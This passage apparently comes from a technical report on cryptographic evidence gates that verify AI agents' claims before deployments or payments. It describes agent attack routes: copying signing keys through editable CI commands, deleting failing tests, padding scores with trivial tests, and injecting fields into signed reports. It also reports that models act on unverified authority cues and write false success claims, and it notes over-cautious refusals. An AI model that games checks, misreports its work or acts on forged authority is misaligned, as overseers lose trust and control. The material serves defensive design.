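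L1 catches honest mistakes, such as a build from code that is missing from the official repository. L2 protects the package after the build, because anyone who changes it or its provenance later would need the platform's key.

The move from L2 to L3 matters most when the worker is an AI agent. During a build, the platform runs commands that the software's developers wrote. If the signing key is on the machine that runs them, a worker that can edit the commands can add one that copies the key. The worker can then sign any provenance, even though the platform formally holds the key. At L3, the platform keeps the key away from these commands. It also prevents one build from influencing another, so a worker can't use a poorly secured project to tamper with a well-secured one.

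The principle applies to the CI service because its tests are also commands that run on its machines, often defined in a file that the worker can edit. If those commands can read the signing key, the CI service's signature is no more trustworthy than the worker's.

Even at L3, the platform runs whatever it receives. If the worker deletes the failing tests, the platform can truthfully sign that the remaining tests passed. The provenance identifies the source version and the build process, so the gate can check that they are the approved ones, but someone has to approve them first. SLSA's levels describe how a package was made and don't measure its quality.

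### Separate keys for separate kinds of statement

A single key for everything a system stores would give the model's guesses the same signature as its tool results. Maxwell avoids this by sorting the possible contents of an agent's long-term memory into seven kinds according to their origin. Signing keys exist for only five of them:

| Kind of statement | Signing key |
|---|---|
| Stated by the user | Yes |
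| Confirmed by the user | Yes |
| Verified tool result | Yes |
| Formal assertion in the Lisp language | Yes |
| Inference | Yes |
| The model's own prose | None |
| Untrusted text from tools or websites | None |

Epistemic Guard has no function for signing the last two kinds, and its database rejects entries without a valid signature from one of the other five. Suppose an agent writes "the deployment succeeded" after a failed deployment. In an ordinary memory, a later session could read this as an established fact, but Epistemic Guard keeps it out of the database. In Maxwell's tests, the database rejected all 50 attempts to store model prose and all 50 attempts with forged keys, and accepted all 200 authorized entries.

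Using separate keys gives weaker protection against theft, because Epistemic Guard derives all five from one secret value, and anyone who obtains that value can compute every key. A faulty program with the key for tool results could also sign a sentence that the model wrote as a tool result. The design mainly protects against confusion between kinds of statement, which is probably the more common problem.

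The model's prose still reaches users, so Epistemic Guard checks it against the signed receipts. If the agent claims to have sent a file but no receipt shows a successful call, the program prompts the agent to correct the claim. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 acceptable replies. Maxwell chose this balance because a false alarm requires only one retry.

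### When an intermediary changes the message

An intermediary sometimes has good reason to change a signed message. Suppose a company's agents reach a hosted language model through a proxy that adds standard instructions to each request, and a gateway then removes customers' names from the answer. The agents receive text that differs from what the model's provider produced, so the provider's signature on the original answer will not verify.

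In AEX, each party that makes a change signs a receipt linking the digest before the change to the digest after it. Let c₀ be the digest of the agent's request and c₁ the digest after the proxy's additions. Let o₀ be the digest of the provider's answer and o₁ the digest after the gateway's redactions:

1. The proxy signs c₀ → c₁.
2. The provider signs that its answer to this request was o₀.
3. The gateway signs o₀ → o₁.
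4. The gateway attaches these receipts to the answer and signs the whole, including c₀, c₁ and o₁.

The agent computes c₀ and o₁ from the request it sent and the answer it received. It then checks every signature and confirms that each receipt begins where the previous one ended. If another program altered the answer on the way, the agent's digest will not match o₁. The agent must also decide for itself which signers it trusts.

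The client can choose to protect only certain parts of a request, for example to let a gateway add a tracking number. AEX then also records which of the protected fields were absent, because a proxy could otherwise insert one without changing the digest. The client's choice applies to every step, so no intermediary can switch to a weaker one.

The agent sees only a digest of the provider's original answer. A gateway could therefore change "failed" to "passed", label the change a redaction and sign a valid receipt for it. Guan says the protocol doesn't establish whether an accepted change was correct or reasonable. The chain identifies who made each change, and the policy has to specify who may make which kind. For a test result, no intermediary needs to change anything, so the gate should require the CI service's original envelope.

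Guan was motivated by an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. Nearly half of the endpoints examined failed a check of the model's identity. AEX gives the client a named signer to hold responsible, but a signed answer does not show which model produced it. In 100 runs of a prototype with a simulated model and no production service, every chain passed verification, and the median verification time was at most 1.5 milliseconds.

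### When a machine describes itself

A machine's statement that it runs approved software appears to be just another self-report. *Remote attestation* makes such a statement acceptable by taking it from a part of the machine that the software cannot alter. Suppose that a worker wants to run the tests on its own machine, inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area that the machine's other software cannot read or change. In the terms of Birkholz and colleagues, the procedure could work as follows:

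1. The gate supplies a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
2. The protected hardware computes a digest of the test program, called a *measurement*. It signs the measurement together with the random number and a digest of the test output. The result is the *evidence*.
3. The chip's manufacturer supplies an *endorsement*, for example a certificate confirming that the signing key exists only inside a genuine chip.
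4. The publisher of the test program supplies a *reference value*, the digest of the approved version.
5. A *verifier* compares the evidence with the endorsement and the reference value, then signs an *attestation result*.
6. The gate checks the verifier's signature and applies its own policy.

The worker's machine produces the evidence, but the trusted parties are the manufacturer, the publisher and the verifier. If the worker changes one line of the test program, the measurement no longer matches the reference value.

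Within the machine, too, each layer measures the next instead of itself. In one of Birkholz and colleagues' examples, read-only memory measures the program that starts the computer, and that program measures the operating system before handing over control. Nothing measures the first layer, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it.

A gate could do the verifier's job, but it would have to handle reports from every type of chip. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, has called for a standard format because the reports of AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA differ. With a separate verifier, the gate needs only the verifier's public key to check attestation results. The worker can carry the result to the gate (the passport model), or the gate can forward the worker's evidence to the verifier (the background-check model). The passport model suits a worker that already acts as a courier,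 while the background-check model gives the gate a fresh assessment each time.

The evidence shows that a particular program ran, but not that it ran on the right data. The approved test program could correctly report zero failures for an empty folder, so the signed output should include a digest of the build that was tested. A genuine chip may also belong to the wrong party. Birkholz and colleagues note that a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, rather than every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

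Salfeld-Nebgen proposes the same approach for calculations, such as a drug dose. The agent runs code whose digest the gate has registered after an audit, and submits proof that this code produced the result. The proof can come from a TEE or be a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical proof that anyone can check without seeing the private inputs. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer, but it usually takes far more computation to produce. In both cases, the gate relies on whoever audited the code. If the agent enters the wrong body weight, the gate gets a valid proof of a wrong dose, so the patient-record system should sign the weight.

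Several proposals apply these methods to agents themselves:

- Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, run an agent and an open-source safety filter in a TEE. Users can then verify that the advertised filter ran before a response. The filter may still have missed something.
- The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft on records of agents' conversations, uses this kind of evidence to show how software made a record. This would give a harness's log some outside support.
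- The Confidential Computing Consortium wants to tie an agent's identity to a measurement of its code instead of a shared secret. Every software update would then change the measurement. If the agent calls a model hosted elsewhere, a measurement of the agent's own code would not cover that model.

Remote attestation also reveals a lot about a machine. An attacker who sees evidence that it runs outdated software can work out which weaknesses to target, so Birkholz and colleagues expect machines to send sensitive evidence only to verifiers they trust.

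### Proving something about a confidential record

The contents of an attestation can be as sensitive as a machine's configuration. CCTI (the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure), a research centre with British government funding, gives the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. A potential supplier's agent claims that the company's production meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are stable. The records supporting these claims are confidential, and the two companies have never worked together. At present they would need human auditors to check the claims, and CCTI considers auditors too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

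Sending a digest of the record instead is unsafe because, as Guan warns, outsiders can guess short records from their digests. If the record is just a carbon figure between 1 and 1,000, the manufacturer can hash all thousand possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the record before hashing prevents this, but the digest alone doesn't show whether the figure is low.

The simplest solution is for the institution that holds the record to sign only the answer. A bank could state that the supplier's reserves exceed a certain amount without giving the balance. But the bank has to answer every new question, and it may learn who is asking. Alternatively, the supplier can run an approved program on the signed record inside a TEE and release only its yes-or-no output. The manufacturer then relies on the chip's maker as well as the source of the record.

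With a zero-knowledge proof, the institution signs the record once and the supplier can then answer many questions about it. Suppose that an independent metering company signs a record r of the emissions per component, and that the manufacturer's limit is 40 kilograms. The supplier proves the following statement without revealing r or the signature:

There are a record r and a signature σ such that Verify(metering company's public key, r, σ) = valid and emissions(r) ≤ 40.

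The manufacturer learns that the metering company signed a figure of at most 40, but not whether it was 12 or 39. As with the test result, the statement should also require that r names the right factory, component and period. Otherwise the supplier could use the record of its cleanest factory. The statement should also include the manufacturer's request identifier, so that nobody can reuse the proof elsewhere.

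Each proof still reveals a little about the hidden number. Ten proofs with well-chosen limits are enough to identify a whole number between 1 and 1,000, so the supplier should restrict how many it provides. How far the manufacturer can trust a proof also depends on who signed the record. If the supplier holds the metering key, it is reporting on itself, and the manufacturer cannot read the record.

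CCTI announced its launch on 9 November 2026, with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It plans to develop attestations that bind data to their sources, and proofs that combine several attestations without disclosing the data. It also wants to develop ways for agents to assess such evidence, negotiate terms and prove how they reasoned. It hypothesizes that agents with these tools will reach agreements that humans, or agents without cryptography, would not.

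The funding programme's terms are in ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026). Projects last at most 18 months, with possible renewal, which is short for such a broad plan. CCTI also aims to do without trusted intermediaries, which is only partly possible when the claims concern the physical world. Cryptography can replace an auditor who compares documents, but somebody still has to check that the meter is attached to the right machine.

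## How language models treat signed and unsigned claims

A developer could skip the gate, put the attestations in the worker's prompt with a description of who signed them, and let the language model decide which claims to accept. This would save the work of maintaining keys and policies, and a model can handle cases that policy writers didn't foresee. Whether it is safe depends on how models respond to information about a claim's source, which several 2026 studies measured.

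### The same claim in a true and a false world

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested agents on tasks such as paying a $100 expense claim. The agent receives a message saying that the expense has been approved, but it cannot see the record of whether it actually was. It can pay (the *protected action*), take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Each task has a true world, where the record confirms the approval, and a false world, where it does not. The agent's prompt is the same in both.

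No model can tell these worlds apart, so any difference between its payment rates in the two is due to chance. It is more useful to measure how far both rates move when the researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as the sender's verified identity. If both rates rise together, the cue has made the model more willing to pay but no better at picking out the true claims.

It may be reasonable for a model to pay more often after seeing an approver's credentials, since outside the experiment a genuine approval is good evidence. But the model responds to a description of credentials, which anyone who can write into the prompt can supply.

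### Cues of authority and identity

One experiment with 24 tasks used a cue that combined a verified identity with delegated authority to approve. In the false world, the cue raised the rate of protected actions by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 33 to 38 points for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The rates in the true world rose by similar amounts. The result covers only these two models because GPT-5.4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not pass the experiment's validity checks.

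A later experiment separated the cues using 60 new tasks and three models. (The researchers did not complete the pilot with GPT-5.4.) The table shows how often each model chose the protected action, first in the false world and then in the true world.

| Cue added to the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsigned) | 0% / 0% | 50% / 57% | 98% / 95% |
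| Wording that asserts authority | 0% / 0% | 50% / 47% | 98% / 98% |
| Verified identity, no authority to approve | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98% / 98% |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope credentials | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 47% / 48% |
| Irrelevant metadata in the same format | 0% / 0% | 83% / 83% | 95% / 98% |

The verified identity stopped Nemotron from paying at all and had no effect on the other two. Irrelevant metadata, which Zhu and colleagues had included as a neutral control, raised Nemotron's payment rate to 83%. Perhaps the mention of identity drew Nemotron's attention to the missing authority, but that doesn't explain the effect of the metadata. Llama paid almost every time, so no cue could have raised its rate much, but bad credentials lowered it to just under half of trials. Claude never paid, so the experiment could not have detected a cue that made it more cautious.

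The two experiments used different synthetic tasks, so their effect sizes are not comparable. But they show that a developer cannot assume that adding source information will make a model more careful, or even that it will affect two models the same way.

### Labels with a written rule

The best evidence for leaving the decision to the model comes from a study of agents' long-term memory. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a stored claim, such as the user's home city, and then a task that needed it. In 350 cases the user had stated the claim, which permitted the action, and in another 350 the claim came from a source without that authority, such as a third party's report in a tool's output.

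| Information given with the stored claim | Acted without authority | Acted correctly with authority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Source described in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Authority label and a rule for using it | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Description, label and rule | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Describing the source in prose helped only a little. A fixed label with a rule attached was far more effective and did not make the models refuse legitimate actions. A general warning that memory might be unreliable roughly halved the rates of both legitimate and illegitimate actions.

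With labels, six of the seven models acted without authority in at most 1.7% of cases. The exception was GPT-5.4 mini, at 33.1% with the label alone and 13.4% with the description as well. A rate of 1.7% may be acceptable for honest mistakes, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be

1 − (1 − 0.017)^50 ≈ 58%

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in five open-weight models on 450 tasks that required the agent to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. They added a statement that contradicted the correct answer. Changing only the statement's marker, from trusted to untrusted, changed the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases, mostly for the better. Untrusted statements still raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%, compared with no added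 statement, even though the prompt contained a rule on which sources had authority.

Without that rule, the error rate with an untrusted statement was 14.9%. Nearly all of the improvement came from Mistral, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, and Llama, whose rate fell from 13.7% to 7.4%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rate did not fall. These are older models and several are small, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Still, as in the other studies, the models responded to a source's standing, but unevenly and not enough to exclude an unauthorized claim.

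### When the label is false

All these experiments protected the labels, but in practice whoever supplies a false claim may also be able to supply its label. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of six agents that wrote claims to a shared memory. An admission policy decided which claims the other agents could see, and a separate model then answered questions from the memory alone.

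One policy let a model judge each claim. As the judge, Claude Opus 5 admitted 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Another policy used a fixed rule that admitted only recent, uncontradicted claims from an authoritative type of source. With Claude agents, the rule admitted only 12% of the false claims, but also only 35% of the true ones. Across all four model families, final answers repeated a falsehood in 6–9% of cases under this rule, compared with 22–47% under the other policies that still produced useful answers.

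The rule relied on a field that declared the type of source. It kept out a reworded copy of a false claim when the researchers gave it to an agent labelled as web text, but when they labelled such a copy as a register document, the final answer was false in 70% of cases. Nidus had the same weakness when it accepted any name in its "witness" field. Moving the decision from a model to a program therefore helps only if the program authenticates the label, for example by checking the register's signature.

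### Repetition can outweigh the source

In a chain of agents, each agent may quote the one before, so the same claim can appear several times in one prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied how this affects 13 open-weight models. They showed each model two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person or thing, and measured how naming the sources changed the probability of choosing table A:

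preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. But when the prompt contained the same social media user's table twice, every model preferred it to the government's. Repeating the table shifted the preference by 30 points on average. Crediting a single copy to two different users shifted it by only 6, so repeating the text had a much larger effect than naming a second user.

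An instruction to ignore repetition reduced the effect but did not reliably restore the original ranking. Extra training of one small model, combined with a simpler instruction to consider the sources, removed up to 79% of the effect. The models were older and had to answer without reasoning first, so current models may well do better. A gate can avoid the problem more simply by counting each signer once, no matter how often the statement appears.

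### Requests and payments with invalid proofs

Zhu and colleagues also compared what models request with what a gate lets through. In 48 tasks, the agent could submit a *proof* (a set of attestations) with its request to carry out the protected action. A program then checked the signatures, what they covered and how recent they were. Each model faced 240 false-world cases with an invalid proof.

| Model | Requested the action | Action carried out |
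|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column were guaranteed by design, since the program rejects every invalid proof and the agents could not bypass it. The request rates are more informative, because without the gate all of those requests would have gone through.

The caution of GPT-5.4 and Claude in one set of tasks doesn't show that they can do without a gate, because Claude's rate of protected actions rose by at least 33 points when the prompt described delegated authority. Llama was inconsistent too. Out-of-date or out-of-scope credentials halved its rate in the experiment on cues, but an old, reused proof lowered it by only 3 points in a test of ten kinds of defect. The reused proof was the only defect that produced a large drop in at least three of the four models,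 probably because a date is visible in the text, whereas a forged signature looks much like a real one.

The gate refused 257 requests in all. After each refusal, the agent received the current official record and chose a safe next step. This is encouraging for systems that can supply the record, but it does not show that agents would recover without it.

In a further experiment on authorization, Llama never requested the action when too few signers had been compromised to produce a valid proof, and always requested it when enough had been. The smallest sufficient number is called the *authority cut*. Llama was the only model in the experiment. Claude and Nemotron gave well-formed answers in the pilot but failed checks on their behaviour, which could exclude a model for being cautious. Llama had also paid on 98% of the unsigned false claims in the experiment on cues, so the authorization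 result is a poor guide to how it treats weak evidence in general.

### Why verification belongs in code

The words "signature valid" in a prompt look the same to the model whether the gate or an attacker wrote them. A better model may be more likely to flag suspicious surrounding text, but the words are not evidence that the signature is valid. The model could run a verification program, but the program would do the checking, and the worker's report of the result would be another unsigned claim. The gate should therefore verify the signature itself and look up the source's authority in its own policy.

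Agents also have to keep the verification result with a claim when they pass it on. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) reports that agents often passed on a claim of permission without mentioning that it was unverified, and that approvals of risky actions then rose sharply. It recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, a separate service records tool calls and signs the messages, so that no agent holds a signing key.

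The model can still help find the evidence. In a further test by Zhan and colleagues, a model identified the message each stored claim came from, and a program assigned an authority label based on the sender's role. Unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while the number of legitimate actions barely changed. The model's choice of message gave 0.6% of the claims too high a label. A worker can help in the same way by telling the gate which test run is relevant.

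Models seem able to use a permission decision that code has already made. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) tested four open-weight models on pairs of cases in which someone withdraws a permission and an agent then tries to export data. In one case the agent's permission depended on the withdrawn one, and in the other it had independent support. Given a trusted "allow" or "deny", the models got both cases right in 15 or 16 of 16 pairs. Given only a short extract of the events, they got both right in at most two. This comparison exaggerates the models' weakness, because a short extract can omit the decisive permission. But models also gave wrong answers when the records contained enough information for a program to work out the right one.

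### What remains for the model to judge

The worker still decides what to request, so it can misunderstand the user and ask to deploy the wrong feature even when every attestation about that feature is genuine. It also has to judge things that no source has recorded, such as whether a feature does what the customer meant. It can show a person its judgment and the evidence, but the gate should not treat that judgment as an established fact.

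A valid proof permits an action without requiring it, so the worker can also be too cautious. In one experiment where the policy required two of three approvers, Claude took the protected action in 0.8% of the cases where it was justified. A gate that stops bad payments cannot make a worker request good ones, so developers need to measure how often legitimate work goes undone as well as how often the gate refuses a request.

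It is less clear whether a model's doubts should affect its permissions. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of security for AI agents, found that existing defences concentrate on an agent's beliefs and plans and neglect authorization. They propose permitting an action only if

trust in the agent's current state / risk of the action ≥ threshold

Under this rule, anything that raises the trust estimate can unlock an action, including persuasive text if a model makes the estimate. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) avoids continuous scores for this reason. Before the run, the operator gives each skill, a package of instructions that an agent can load, one of four verification levels, and the software never raises the level during a session. The two approaches are compatible if the model's estimate can only restrict what the fixed policy allows. A worker that finds an approval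 suspicious could then stop the deployment or call in a person, but it could never proceed without a required signature, however confident it was.

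## Admitting signed facts into a decision

For a program to make the decision instead of the model, it needs a fixed procedure for permitting or refusing the worker's request. Salfeld-Nebgen describes one for the deployment example.

### From request to permission

The organization first decides which actions it will govern in this way. For each one it publishes a contract, a machine-readable file that lists the required attestations and the address of each source. The deployment then takes four steps:

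1. The worker declares its intent to deploy. The gate issues a random request identifier and returns the list of required attestations.
2. The worker takes the identifier to each source. The source checks its own records and signs a statement that includes the identifier.
3. The worker submits the signed statements. The gate checks them and applies the policy to the facts they contain.
4. If the policy permits the deployment, the gate either carries it out or gives the worker a signed token that allows this action and no other.

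In step 3, the gate verifies each signature with the key registered for its source. It confirms that every attestation carries this request's identifier, rejects any that has expired and checks that none is missing. It then merges the payloads into a single set of facts, which is the policy's only input.

The gate records each decision and the attestations behind it in a hash-chained log, so an auditor can verify the signatures again and rerun the policy. A completed action also produces a signed receipt, which the policy for a later action can require. In the prescription example, the gate permits a prescription for a transferred patient only if a receipt shows that an earlier request to release the medical records went through the same system. In a chain of agents, the next agent can present this receipt instead of repeating what the previous agent reported.

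### The deployment with its values

Suppose the three attestations for request int-7f3a reach the gate at 12:03 and expire at 12:05. The CI service's figures below come from Salfeld-Nebgen, and the other figures are the minimum that would satisfy the policy.

| Fact | Source | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests_passed | CI service | true | true |
| coverage | CI service | 94.2 | at least 80 |
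| approvals | Code-review system | 2 | at least 2 |
| unresolved_comments | Code-review system | 0 | 0 |
| critical_vulns | Security scanner | 0 | 0 |
| high_vulns | Security scanner | 0 | 0 |

All six conditions hold, so the gate permits the deployment. The policy has one rule, which requires all six conditions, and the gate refuses whatever the rule does not permit. Coverage of 94.2% therefore cannot make up for a missing approval.

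A points system would not guarantee that every required condition is met. He and Yu (2026) prove in *Cognitive Admission Control* that if unrelated features can raise a score without limit, then for any threshold, some request will reach it without meeting a required condition. For example, if the gate gave points for each passing test, a worker could add trivial tests until their points outweighed the missing approval.

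Now consider four faulty submissions for the same request:

| Fault | What the worker submits | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reused | Last week's genuine pass from the CI service, with another identifier | Binding |
| Expired | The right attestations, but at 12:07 | Freshness |
| Missing | Nothing from the security scanner | Completeness |
| Out of competence | A valid, current CI attestation that also contains "approvals: 2" | Possibly none |

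The last fault can happen without an attack. The CI service may copy some details of the change from the code-review system into its report, and the copy may be out of date. A worker that can edit the test configuration might also be able to add a field to the report before the service signs it.

### What happens to "approvals: 2"

If only one person approved the change, the outcome depends on how the gate merges the payloads. The gate adds the source's name to a field's name only when two sources supply a field with the same name.

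If the code-review system reports "approvals: 1", the two names collide and the gate relabels both fields. The policy refers to plain "approvals", which no longer exists, so the gate should refuse the change. This result is right only by luck, because the same collision would block a change with two genuine approvals.

But suppose an update to the code-review system renamed its "approvals" field to "approval_count", so that the two sources' fields no longer collide. The completeness check still succeeds, because it counts attestations, not the fields inside them. The CI service's figure enters the set of facts as "approvals", all six conditions hold, and the gate deploys a change that only one person approved. The published checks therefore do not reliably stop this fault. Each action's contract specifies a format for the sources' output, and a gate that enforced it strictly might catch the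 extra field, but the published sequence has no such step.

A capability profile, described earlier, closes the gap. The CI service's profile lists only test results and coverage, so the gate ignores the number of approvals the service reports. That leaves no approvals, so the gate refuses. Koch's strict version would reject the whole CI attestation.

A simpler repair would be for the gate to label every fact with its source and for the policy to refer to "code_review.approvals". This puts the rule of source authority in the policy, which is enough for three sources and one action. With dozens of policies, authors would have to write the rule correctly in each one, and a shared table of profiles would be easier to maintain.

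### Six steps from a file to an authorized action

Koch arranges as a ladder the conditions that evidence must meet. The table applies each step to the deployment and shows how evidence can meet that step and still fail the next.

| Step | Meaning | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The evidence exists | The test report breaks off halfway |
| Structurally complete | It has the required fields in the right format | It is a report on code style, which does not establish that tests passed |
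| Sufficient | Authorized sources cover every required property | The tests ran on the previous build |
| Admissible | It matches this build and this version of the policy, and is current | The code review is still open |
| Eligible | All claims, approvals, risks and exceptions are in order | Someone withdraws an approval before the deployment starts |
| Effect-authorized | A last check, just before the action, succeeds | The server fails halfway through the deployment |

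Passing one step does not guarantee passing the next, because each step depends on information that the earlier ones do not use. A format check uses the report but not the list of required properties, and a check of the properties does not compare the report with the build about to go live. He and Yu prove a version of this for access rights, with an argument much like the lemma about two histories with the same log. Their example is a database failover, in which an agent promotes a standby copy to replace the main database. The agent may have permission to do this whether or not the old database has stopped accepting changes. A check that uses only the permission gives the same answer in both cases, so it cannot show that the failover is safe.

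"Approvals: 2" fails at the third step. Salfeld-Nebgen's gate checks format, binding and time, but not whether an authorized source supplied each property.

Two of Koch's rules protect the ladder from its users. The first freezes the criteria once verification begins, so a team whose build reaches 78% coverage can propose a lower floor for future builds but cannot apply it to that one. The second requires the gate's receipt to record the claims the gate rejected or found out of date as well as those it admitted, so a later reader can see which step failed.

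### Verified and accepted

Gates often report that evidence is "verified", which can refer to almost any step on the ladder. *Authority Documents and Scoped Authority for Agent-Action Evidence* (Schrock, 2026) distinguishes verified evidence from accepted evidence. Evidence is *verified* if its signatures and structure are correct for a given key. It is *accepted* if the relying party has decided that this key, its owner and the source of the owner's authority are good enough for the action in question.

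Schrock's document, like Bondar's proposal for certifying sources, is an Internet-Draft and not a standard. It expires on 5 February 2027 and, according to its preamble, should be cited only as work in progress.

The draft's sample record concerns a chief financial officer, Ada, who may release payments of up to $50,000 during 2026. The company's registry has signed a proof of this authority. Suppose that the signature verifies in each of the following cases. The gate should still refuse the payment:

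- The payment is for $60,000.
- The payment is for €40,000. The limit is in dollars, and the draft does not allow the gate to convert currencies.
- The request does not state an amount.
- A key that came with the proof verifies the signature, but the gate cannot trace that key to an issuer it trusts.
- Ada requested the payment herself, and the policy requires a second person. The registry cannot settle this, so the gate has to compare the signed identities of the requester and the approver.

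In the logic of "says" and "controls", verifying a proof establishes only "K says s", meaning that principal K made statement s. To conclude s, the relying party must also accept further premises, such as "K controls s", which means that K is trusted on s. Two companies can therefore verify the same proof and reach different decisions. One company can also require stronger evidence for moving money than for a minor change. Schrock treats control of a web domain, an entry in a public log and an endorsement by another organization as evidence that a relying party may weigh but that does not oblige it to accept anything.

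The draft also has an *indeterminate* result for evidence that is neither good nor bad. For example, if the gate must confirm that Ada is still the financial officer at 12:00, but the staff directory was last updated at 06:00, her authority is indeterminate. The gate must then refuse unless its policy allows for a six-hour delay. Signing the old data again does not change the result.

### Evidence that conflicts or is missing

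An indeterminate fact and a false one both lead to refusal, so it may seem pointless to distinguish them. He and Yu's system does so for every condition in its policy. It looks for valid evidence that the condition holds and for valid evidence that it does not:

| | No valid evidence against | Valid evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Valid evidence for | Satisfied | Unknown (conflict) |
| No valid evidence for | Unknown (missing) | Violated |

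A policy may rank its sources, in which case lower-ranked evidence cannot contradict higher-ranked evidence. If evidence of equal rank conflicts, the program must leave the condition unknown rather than break the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the attestation with the lower serial number.

The gate then has five possible responses. It *permits* the action if every required condition is satisfied and *denies* it if any is violated. If some conditions are unknown, it *defers* the decision and lists the missing evidence, or *escalates* the request to a person if an approval is missing. It *aborts* if it cannot complete the evaluation within its limits.

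Koch's rule that a single failure defeats a claim is stricter, which suits tests that should always give the same result. The approach of He and Yu allows a policy to resolve the conflict, for example by ranking a fresh run in a clean environment above the others. Such a policy should limit the number of reruns.

A gate should keep "cannot tell" apart from "false" for three reasons, the most serious being that a gate that confuses them can permit something it should refuse. Salfeld-Nebgen's prescription policy requires an extra authorization if the drug is a controlled substance. If no source has stated whether it is, a program that reads the missing value as "false" will skip that requirement. In the deployment example, a program that makes the same mistake will read a missing count of critical vulnerabilities as zero. An unknown value has to block the action whether the action requires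 the fact to be true or false.

The distinction also determines what should happen next. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) considers a program that checks a worker's data file and encounters a file that will not open properly. If the bad file is the worker's own, the program should reject the work and tell the worker to repair it. If the bad file is the program's reference data, which the worker may not change, another attempt would be useless and the run should stop. The error looks the same in both cases, so the program needs a list written beforehand of which files belong to whom. The paper gives the program three verdicts: pass, reject and incapacity.

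On this view, an empty file from the worker is a reason to reject the work, since producing the file was the worker's job. If the scanner has sent no attestation, however, the gate has no information about vulnerabilities, and the worker should ask the scanner again before changing any code.

Finally, mixing the two verdicts distorts the gate's record. Twenty-four of Bhardwaj and colleagues' checkers used to report that they could not judge when the worker's file was empty or malformed. As a result, 84 of 233 test cases counted as "not judged" and were left out of the error rate, which looked perfect because the difficult cases were missing.

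Some designs have no separate verdict for an unavailable policy. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the gate can allow, deny or escalate an action, and it denies every action while its policy is unavailable. That is safe, but the log should state the reason, or an operator might mistake a broken server for a series of forbidden requests.

### Waivers

Sometimes an organization wants to go ahead although a condition has failed. An urgent security fix may have only 78% coverage, and waiting for more tests could be the greater risk. Koch distinguishes five decisions that people tend to lump together as "signing it off":

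| Decision | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Suspends a criterion within a limited scope and time | The coverage floor does not apply to this fix until Friday |
| Concession | Accepts a known defect in one case | This build may go live with a misaligned button |
| Dispensation | Changes when a duty is due | The second reviewer may read the change the day after deployment |
| Acceptance of residual risk | Accepts the possible consequences, while the failed check remains failed | A director accepts that an attacker might exploit a known weakness |
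| Deferral | Leaves the matter open | None of the work may advance yet |

An authorized person must grant the exception, and it must be current and cover this exact case. The gate then reports "waived" instead of "pass". If it reported "pass", the next agent would treat a build at 78% as having met the standard and might base further decisions on that.

Some checks allow no exceptions, including those on identity, the integrity of the gate and its receipts, and the binding to a particular build. A director may accept low test coverage for a build but may not accept another build's test results for it, because without the binding nobody would know which build the exception applied to.

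Under He and Yu's rule, an approval cannot override a violated condition. This seems to leave no room for waivers, so an organization would have to write any exception into the policy itself. Both approaches prevent a manager's approval of the deployment from silently counting as a passed test.

### What evidence gates cost and gain

There is little field data on these approaches. Salfeld-Nebgen's protocol exists as a proof of concept, and Schrock's draft as published reference code. Koch has a reference implementation and a plan for a field study. Adoption is also low, although the figures are from the summer. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, examined the documentation of twelve public agent systems and found that only two described something like a gate that requires evidence before accepting work as complete.

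Five studies do report measurements, though of rather different systems:

- He and Yu ran a prototype on a simulated database, with 30 variations of each of 13 scenarios. No language model took part.
- Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged files on purpose, then tested whether their checking programs noticed.
- Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested Sauron, a verifier that uses a language model to check an assistant's work against the run's record and the final state of the data. They inserted a fault into each of 637 runs and kept a clean version for comparison.
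- Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, gave coding agents 20 real programming tasks, with and without a strict gate that controlled every handoff. Each attempt had 30 minutes.
- Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, audited the gates in the development of their company's own commercial design product.

| Study | Wrong acceptances | Wrong refusals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
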